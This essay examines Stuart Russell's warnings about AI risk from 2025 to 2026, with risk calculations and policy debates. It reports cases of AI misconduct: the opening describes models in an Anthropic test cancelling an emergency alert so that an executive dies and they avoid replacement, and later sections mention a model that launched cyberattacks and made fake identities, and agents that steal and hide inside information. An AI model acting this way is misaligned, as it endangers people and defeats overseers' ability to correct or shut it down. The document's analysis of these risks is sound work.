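By December 2025 Russell had better evidence that an AI system could act to preserve itself. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a two-hour interview with the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett on the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*, he described experiments in which AI systems let a person die in a hypothetical scenario to avoid being switched off. He was probably referring to a test published that June by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the test, an executive who plans to replace the model is trapped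 in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models Anthropic tested canceled it in at least some runs. Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived, so the result is poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it does show that a system can act to preserve itself without being programmed to.

The coffee robot argument still applies when a machine acquires its goals instead of having them written by people, because it does not depend on where the goal came from. The Midas story applies less well, since wording a goal better does not help if the machine's goals come from somewhere else.

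Language models also complicate Russell's third principle, that machines should learn from human choices. In 2017 he cited the written record of human behavior as a reason for optimism, but he wanted machines to use it to infer people's motives. A machine trained to imitate a bribe-taking official might instead acquire the official's motives as its own.

Companies try to correct their models by paying thousands of people to rate the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Russell compared this to saying "bad dog" and hoping the dog learns. He said OpenAI boasted that its new model misbehaved 29% less often than the previous one. OpenAI actually claimed that GPT-4 followed company policy on sensitive requests 29% more often, which is a different quantity. The method is closer to Russell's own proposal than his comparison suggests, because the machine learns about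 people's preferences from people. Usually, however, engineers turn the ratings into a fixed score and train the model to maximize it, which follows the "standard model" of AI that Russell objects to.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed it. Russell complained on *Radio Davos* that people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. He said its purpose was to let regulation catch up, since the technology was moving fast and governments move slowly. Six months was very short for that purpose, given that the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 and the act did not come into force until August 2024.

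Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. It cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who replied that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, said that only governments could enforce a pause and that having them halt a technology they did not understand would be terrible policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, refused to sign because he thought its demands were too modest.

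Russell disputed the claim that nobody can regulate technology. He argued that people board airplanes because strict rules govern aircraft design and pilot training, and that police fine speeding drivers without waiting for them to kill someone. Nobody, he said, would accept a nuclear operator's excuse that it was difficult to stop a plant from exploding. He also rejected Yann LeCun's description of him as a prophet of doom, saying he was asking for work on containment, not predicting that it would fail.

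He also argued that regulation can save an industry. The number of new nuclear plants per year fell by a factor of about ten after Chernobyl, he said, so anyone who wants to destroy an industry should leave it unregulated until it has a disaster. But construction starts had peaked a decade before the accident and then declined, partly because plants cost so much, and Russell himself pointed out that nuclear engineers already put most of their effort into safety. Genetic engineering was a better precedent. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restrict risky experiments. Paul Berg, one of the organizers, wrote in 2008 that it is too late to regulate a technology once commercial interests dominate the discussion.

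Russell most wanted a rule banning machines from posing as people. He called the ban a "gateway drug" for governments that had lost the habit of regulating technology companies. He also wanted governments to fine companies whose systems give the public unlicensed medical, legal or investment advice, though licensed doctors could still use AI to help with a diagnosis. These rules address present problems, so he and Gebru were closer on policy than their dispute suggests.

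In July 2023 Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He asked for an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Under his proposal, companies would have to withdraw any system that broke the rules. Fortune (2023) reported in September that he wanted governments around the world to adopt such red lines.

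Russell insisted that if a company cannot get its system to follow the rules, it cannot release the system. That may amount to the ban he denied asking for. Language models make things up because they produce plausible words, and he considered this a basic design fault that feedback would not easily fix. A strict rule against false and damaging statements about real people would therefore have taken every chatbot of the time off the market. He was blunter in an interview in May. Although he had refused in 2017 even to consider giving up AI, he now said that anyone who could not explain how to keep power over more powerful machines should "stop doing the research", according to The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'*.

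The laboratories did not pause. Russell had been encouraged to hear that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but the company released a model of that name in August 2025.

### Greed, Chernobyl and the button

In the *Diary Of A CEO* interview, Russell still used the Midas story to warn against badly stated wishes, but Midas now also stood for the companies and investors whose greed is "driving us to pursue a technology that will end up consuming us". Machines that are uncertain about their objectives would help with badly stated wishes but not with greed, because a company in a hurry can decline to build them. This is why Russell talks so much about governments in his later interviews.

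Russell told Bartlett that spending on AGI would reach a trillion dollars the following year, 50 times the budget of the Manhattan Project. Safety teams inside the companies seldom have the authority to stop a release. He thought scientists had little influence on policymakers compared with companies offering $50 billion checks, and he advised listeners to contact their political representatives.

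Russell's most striking evidence was a private conversation with the head of a leading AI company. The executive thought that either a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would force governments to regulate, or there would be no such disaster and people would lose control altogether. Fridman had raised the first possibility in 2018, and the executive considered it the better one. Russell gave more detail to the British journalist Damian Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. The disaster might be an attack on financial markets that causes a global recession, a collapse of communications or a small engineered pandemic. The executive felt unable to slow down because the company would replace anyone who tried.

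Russell has not named the executive, so nobody can check the story or ask what the executive has done to support regulation. Believing that only governments can end a race is also convenient for someone who wants to stay in it. But the story fits Russell's wider argument, since a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors whether or not its chief executive is sincere.

Bartlett raised the usual objection that China would win if the United States stopped. Russell replied that China regulates AI strictly and cares more about spreading it through the economy than about being first to AGI. He blamed "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, for the story that China has no rules. He also compared the competition to a race toward a cliff, in which the leader reaches the edge first. In 2023 he had complained that people say "but China" as if it settled every argument.

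Russell was right that China has rules on AI, but he had overestimated them before. On *Radio Davos* he described new Chinese regulations that some people read as a ban on language models, because they required AI output to be true. Those regulations were a draft. The final version, in July 2023, asked companies to take steps to improve accuracy, and Chinese chatbots went on general release the next month. The government tests models before release, but largely for forbidden political content, which has little to do with losing control of them. Russell's cliff analogy also persuades only people who already expect disaster. A government that put the risk at 1% might prefer that risk to a rival's victory, and would need an agreement it could verify before slowing down.

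Much of the interview concerned what people would do if the technology worked. Russell regards a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as an "admission of failure", because it implies that most people have no economic role. He still expected people to find work in helping others directly, for example as therapists or coaches. Countries without their own AI industry could come to depend on the American companies that own the machines. Russell told Whitworth that he keeps asking people to describe how a world without work might function, and that nobody has been able to.

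When Bartlett asked whether he would press a button to stop all progress in AI, Russell said, "Not yet." He thought there was still a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. Podcasts Distilled's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of the episode, adds that he would press a button that paused AI for 50 years. He was "on the fence" about one that stopped it forever, and leaned toward pressing it if things went on as they were. He still saw AI's original purpose, to give people more powerful tools, as good, but he thought companies were building imitation humans to replace people.

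Two months earlier he had signed a statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 800 people had signed at its release, but not Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Musk. Russell later told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026) that the statement only set conditions and was not meant as a demand for a ban. The text does call for a conditional prohibition, and since Russell thinks nobody currently knows how to meet the safety condition, in practice it would be a ban for now.

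He told Whitworth that he did not expect language models to lead to AGI and that they might already have reached a plateau, but the next year's models did not support that guess. He put the chance of the AI investment bubble bursting at 75% and hoped a burst would give researchers a decade to work on safer designs. He still disagreed with Yudkowsky, who saw no way to make a superintelligent machine safe. Russell thought there was a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" to safety, but that nobody was following it.

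### Russian roulette and acceptable risk

Russell told Bartlett that AI companies were "playing Russian roulette with every human being on earth without our permission". He repeated the comparison to the news agency AFP, as Tristan Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026). With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of dying is one in six, or about 17%. Whitworth lists estimates of 25% from Amodei, 20% from Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, so two of the three are higher than the risk in Russian roulette.

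Some of the figures cover catastrophes that most people would survive, as well as extinction. Whitworth defines the number as the probability that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity, and that September Amodei said things might go "really, really badly". Russell's complaint about permission holds whichever figure is used.

Russell made a more precise claim to Whitworth. He reasoned that if society accepts a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Those multiples correspond to a risk of about 0.1%, far below any figure in Whitworth's list. The executives' figures give much larger multiples. For example, 25% divided by one in 100 million is 25 million. On the podcast Russell spoke of multiple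 millions, which is closer.

The comparison also mixes his yearly limit with the executives' guesses at the total risk over an unstated period. If a total risk of 25% is spread evenly over 50 years, the yearly risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)<sup>50</sup> = 0.75, so *r* is about 0.57%. That is roughly 570,000 times the looser limit and falls inside the range he gave.

| Estimated risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million, if the risk is for one year | Multiple of 1 in a billion, if the risk is for one year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million, if spread over 50 years |
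|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 100 million | 210,000 |
| 1 in 6 | 17 million | 170 million | 360,000 |
| 20% | 20 million | 200 million | 450,000 |
| 25% | 25 million | 250 million | 570,000 |

Nothing in the interview suggests that Russell did this conversion, but it shows how much the answer depends on a period that nobody specified.

Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown by listing the sequences of failures that could cause one and combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup systems. The AI figures are personal judgments rather than calculations of this kind, and on The Diary Of A CEO Russell called the 25% guesswork. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases similar enough to count and no accepted theory to calculate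 from. They also argued that forecasters who do well on ordinary questions have no track record on events like this one.

The disagreement among forecasters supports them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Yet even 0.38%, spread over the 78 years to 2100, is about 5,000 times Russell's looser annual limit. Anyone who rejects his conclusion has to reject either the limit or the practice of assigning these probabilities.

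Since there is no good estimate of the risk, Russell wants developers to prove mathematically that it is below one in 100 million per year before they release a system. They reply that they cannot. His comparison with nuclear power also gives a reason for caution about such proofs. Power reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and at least five have melted down. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, far more often than once in ten million years.

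## Interviews and courtroom testimony in 2026

### Proof before release

Early in 2026, Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* interviewed Russell at DLD, an innovation conference in Munich, in a session called "How Not to Destroy the World with AI". Russell repeated his demand that developers prove a system safe before releasing it. According to The New World's *Germansplaining* column about the session, he compared his limit for the risk of extinction, one in 100 million, to the risk from an asteroid.

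Russell also told the audience that the companies "haven't the faintest idea how these systems actually work", because they grow the systems instead of designing them. This was hardly controversial by September, when *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the people who make AI admit they can't fully control it because they don't fully understand it. He took some of the blame, because his 1994 textbook had missed the King Midas problem.

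In *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, the English version of his Handelsblatt interview at the same conference, Bomke (2026) asked Russell when he had gone from optimist to sceptic. Russell rejected the word "sceptic", arguing that nobody calls an engineer a sceptic about nuclear energy for stopping reactors from exploding. He also denied that the 2025 statement on superintelligence was a call for a ban. He said companies should have to prove that AGI is safe and benefits people.

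Russell admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI. An airplane should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, but an AI system has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might do harm. He therefore returned to his red lines, the acts an AI system must never commit, which now included advising terrorists on biological weapons. But a list of forbidden acts, like a list of goals, can leave things out, and Russell himself had used tax law to show that clever agents find such gaps. The red lines work better as a test that developers must pass first, because a developer who cannot guarantee that a system will never copy itself cannot guarantee anything subtler.

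Russell told Handelsblatt that a rule is effective only if obeying it necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and that the acceptable level for extinction was probably zero. No one could prove that a real machine poses exactly zero risk, so the limit he gave on stage is more useful.

In February he repeated the argument at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he told the news agency AFP that governments were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies take this risk. Bove reported that Russell believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that none can do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive. In Munich he had predicted that investors would eventually remove the chief executives anyway, once a rival company had put a machine in charge and done better.

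Russell's guess about the executives looked more plausible by the autumn. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Executives risk little by making a public appeal, however, and it does not show who would sign a binding agreement.

### Breakthroughs and the results of 2026

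On the AI Futures podcast, also in February, Russell said AGI was still several major breakthroughs away. He argued that since 2012 researchers have worked almost entirely on training circuits, which are networks with adjustable connection strengths, although programs are "massively more expressive and capable than circuits".

For example, a program of a few lines can add two numbers of any length, because it repeats one step for each digit. A circuit without loops needs separate parts for each digit, so one built for 20-digit numbers cannot add 21-digit ones. Russell said people can learn from four or five examples what current systems may need four or five billion to learn. According to a published summary of the episode, he thought companies had been able to ignore such limits only by adding more data and computing power. He compared them to engineers who see a steam generator the size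 of a living room and keep enlarging it until they have a power station.

This criticism applies less to whole AI systems than to a single network. A language model that works through a problem in writing feeds each new word back into the circuit, so it runs the same circuit thousands of times, like a loop in a program, and can use its own text as memory. It can also write ordinary programs and run them. Russell had told Handelsblatt that "reasoning models", which search many possible lines of thought, were closer to AGI than pure language models but probably still not enough.

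Seven months after the podcast, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In October, an internal Claude model found a surprisingly fast method for a basic logic problem, and no similar dispute has arisen. Anthropic reported in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that the model had found the core of the method without human input.

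These results refute the idea that AI had reached a plateau. They also make Russell's 2016 remark that nobody knew how to make a machine do creative science out of date. His doubts about programming have held up poorly too. On the podcast he said that gains in programmers' productivity might be illusory, because developers have to check and repair AI-written code. By November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI wastes programmers' time, though it doesn't show that AI makes whole companies more productive.

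The results don't show how many breakthroughs AGI still needs. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work. That fits Russell's complaint about brute force, though it also shows how much brute force can achieve. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a proof checker can detect wrong steps, and nothing comparable exists for running a company or raising a child.

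According to a Russian news report, АПН's *В OpenAI создали приближенную к AGI модель* (2026), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the model GPT-6 Astra as AGI, but other researchers disagreed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, so Russell can still say that AGI has not arrived.

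Russell never based his warning on his forecast. He told Handelsblatt there was a 25% chance that the breakthroughs would come before investors lost patience. He thought this would be worse than a crash, because companies would then have AGI without knowing how to control it. If fewer breakthroughs remain than he thought, there is less time to solve that problem. In June he warned that humanity was losing control of AI, according to *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), a German news report.

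### The Musk trial

On May 4 Russell testified in a federal court in Oakland, California. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was suing the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Russell was the only expert witness to speak directly about AI technology, according to PoweredByAI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026), a copy of a TechCrunch report. His rate was $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. The fee is a reason to check for bias, but Russell had been making much the same arguments in public for years.

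The jury did not hear Russell's main warning about AI, that it could cause human extinction. Four days before he testified, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers granted a request from OpenAI's lawyers to bar him from discussing extinction or catastrophe. Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, protested that "we all could die because of AI". The judge replied that Russell could testify about the risks she had found credible. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), she added that a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI's danger to humanity, but that this case was not about that.

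Russell told the court about discrimination by race and gender, lost jobs, misinformation, cyberattacks and misalignment, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend. He also described emotional attachments to chatbots that drive some users into psychosis. He knew about the psychosis partly from messages he had described on AI Futures, sent by people who believe that a chatbot is conscious and has instructed them to write to him.

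His other argument was about a "winner take all" struggle. "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage", he said, and its lead would keep growing. In February, however, he had said, "Whoever gets AGI first, everyone loses", because nobody knows how to control it. The two statements are consistent if companies race for the advantage and then lose control of what they have built, but the judge's ruling allowed him to present only the argument about the race.

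eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) compared his argument to a RAND report that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

An example with invented numbers shows what the missing testimony would have added. Two equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 100. A company that rushes while its rival is careful wins nine times out of ten. Each company that rushes creates a separate 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The table gives one company's average payoff.

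| Cost of a disaster | Both careful | It rushes alone | Rival rushes alone | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize only | 50 | 72 | 8 | 32 |
| The prize and a further loss of 200 for each company | 50 | 32 | −32 | −40 |

If a disaster destroys only the prize, rushing is always the better choice, so both companies rush and end up with 32 instead of 50. If each company also loses 200 in a disaster, neither gains by rushing. Extinction is a loss of that kind, so executives who took it seriously would have a selfish reason to be careful. They might still race if they thought a reckless rival would cause the disaster anyway. If a second company's rushing added no further risk, joining in would be the better choice however large the loss.

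In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers narrowed the legal relevance of Russell's testimony by establishing that he was not there to review OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its internal safety policies. They also used Musk's posts and messages to question his motives, since his own company, xAI, was competing to build AGI. The judge had made a similar point to Molo, saying that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands.

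Russell told the court there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". But eWeek pointed out that Musk had to connect this tension to a decision by OpenAI that broke a specific promise. The tension existed from the start, because Musk and Altman both say they founded OpenAI to build AGI safely. A nonprofit trying to be the first to build AGI would face it too, so Russell's testimony could not show that becoming a business had broken the original agreement.

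The jury rejected the lawsuit later that month, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). *The billionaires' duel at the courthouse* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) reports that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether Russell was right.

### Regret over "alignment"

In late September OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had started cyberattacks and created fake identities, according to ИноСМИ's *Новая модель ИИ вышла из-под контроля. Мы сами подписали себе приговор* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wired article. In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said, "I think it's about time".

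In the same interview, Russell said that he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People had taken it to mean that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, which he considers unattainable. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he also rejected the idea that engineers could align a system once and then leave it to run.

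He explained the problem with a laboratory robot that can only move around the building. If someone tells it to go to the elevator, greet a visitor on its screen and bring the visitor back, people can foresee nearly everything that might go wrong, but they can't do that for a system with many more possible actions in the outside world.

Russell had never proposed a machine that knows exactly what people want, so the headline misleadingly suggests that he had given up on his own remedy. One of his three principles in 2017 was that the machine should not know this, and he made the same case in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020).

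The idea is as old as the term. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, it came to Russell on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014, as he listened to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal. He thought AI should support moments like that one, and that designers should not simply give a machine an objective and leave it to act alone.

The wording matters because, in the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of what humans want has no reason to defer to them. If engineers try to build a perfectly aligned machine and get it slightly wrong, the machine will have no reason to accept correction.

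The best argument for calling this a retreat starts from the same game. The robot is uncertain what the shared payoff depends on, but its only objective is to maximize that payoff. In that sense it is perfectly aligned from the start, and Russell's theorem depends on this. If engineers cannot give a machine exactly the goal they intend, they may not be able to give it exactly the goal of serving human preferences either. This is even harder with language models, because their goals emerge in training.

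Russell also used to sound more confident. At TED he said a robot would become more certain as it became more correct, as though it would eventually know what people want. In an exchange published in Noema as *Human-Compatible AI*, he said the variety of human values was "far from impossible to handle".

Russell's words are better read as a restatement. In Noema, he was discussing how a machine could weigh different people's preferences, and he did not promise that it would ever know them exactly. But his remedy does have the gap raised in the objection about the shared payoff, and a better word than "alignment" would not close it.

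The scrapped model also supports LeCun and Pinker's argument to Russell that competent engineers would build in safeguards and test their machines. OpenAI did test the model and held it back. Russell wanted the law to require this. He criticized Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown and asked instead for compulsory government certification before release, as for passenger aircraft. Certification would be difficult because, as he had said in January, inspectors know what a safe airplane does, but nobody has an equally clear definition for AI. His position and Anthropic's were similar. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training.

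### Open weights and locked chips

In November Russell told the Estonian public broadcaster ERR that AI agents might cause a global economic crash by stealing inside information and trading on it. He said they had so far been naive about hiding such thefts but might improve. Dan Bogdanov, director of the information security institute at the Estonian company Cybernetica, had dismissed talk of AI breaking into servers on its own as a smokescreen for more ordinary cyber and economic risks (ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026)). A bank would need many of the same defenses against a thief and a thief's software, but the threat of prison would not deter the software.

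Russell also wanted a way to shut down any AI agent, though he admitted it would be difficult to build. It would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. In 2017 he had rejected a machine that obeys anyone who tries to switch it off, because a child might switch it off in traffic. A secret code would avoid that problem by limiting shutdown to the people who hold it, but anyone who stole it could stop every agent at once.

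Russell's most urgent warning was about open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and change the models. He said that within a year such models could be powerful enough to resemble weapons in the hands of billions of people. Users could remove the safeguards and get help making biological weapons, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), and nobody can recall software that has already spread.

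The main objection is that someone with a model's advice still has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work to make a dangerous pathogen, which rules out nearly all of those billions. But a model that can diagnose failed experiments reduces the skill required, and a few successful users are enough to cause a disaster. Keeping the weights secret also has a drawback, because it leaves the most powerful systems with a few companies, and Russell had warned the court about one company pulling ahead.

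Since nobody can contain the software, Russell suggested building chips with a lock that users could not remove. For example, an authority could approve a model and sign its weights with a secret key. The chip would check the signature and run the model only if the signature was valid. Removing the model's safeguards would change its weights, so the signature would no longer match.

Such a lock would also stop harmless changes, and people download open models largely to adapt them. If the chip allowed unsigned programs for other purposes, it would have to detect a disguised model from its arithmetic, which looks much like the arithmetic in a weather forecast or a video game. If it allowed only signed programs, the authority would decide what everyone could compute. Chips that people already own have no lock, so they could still run any model small enough to fit on them.
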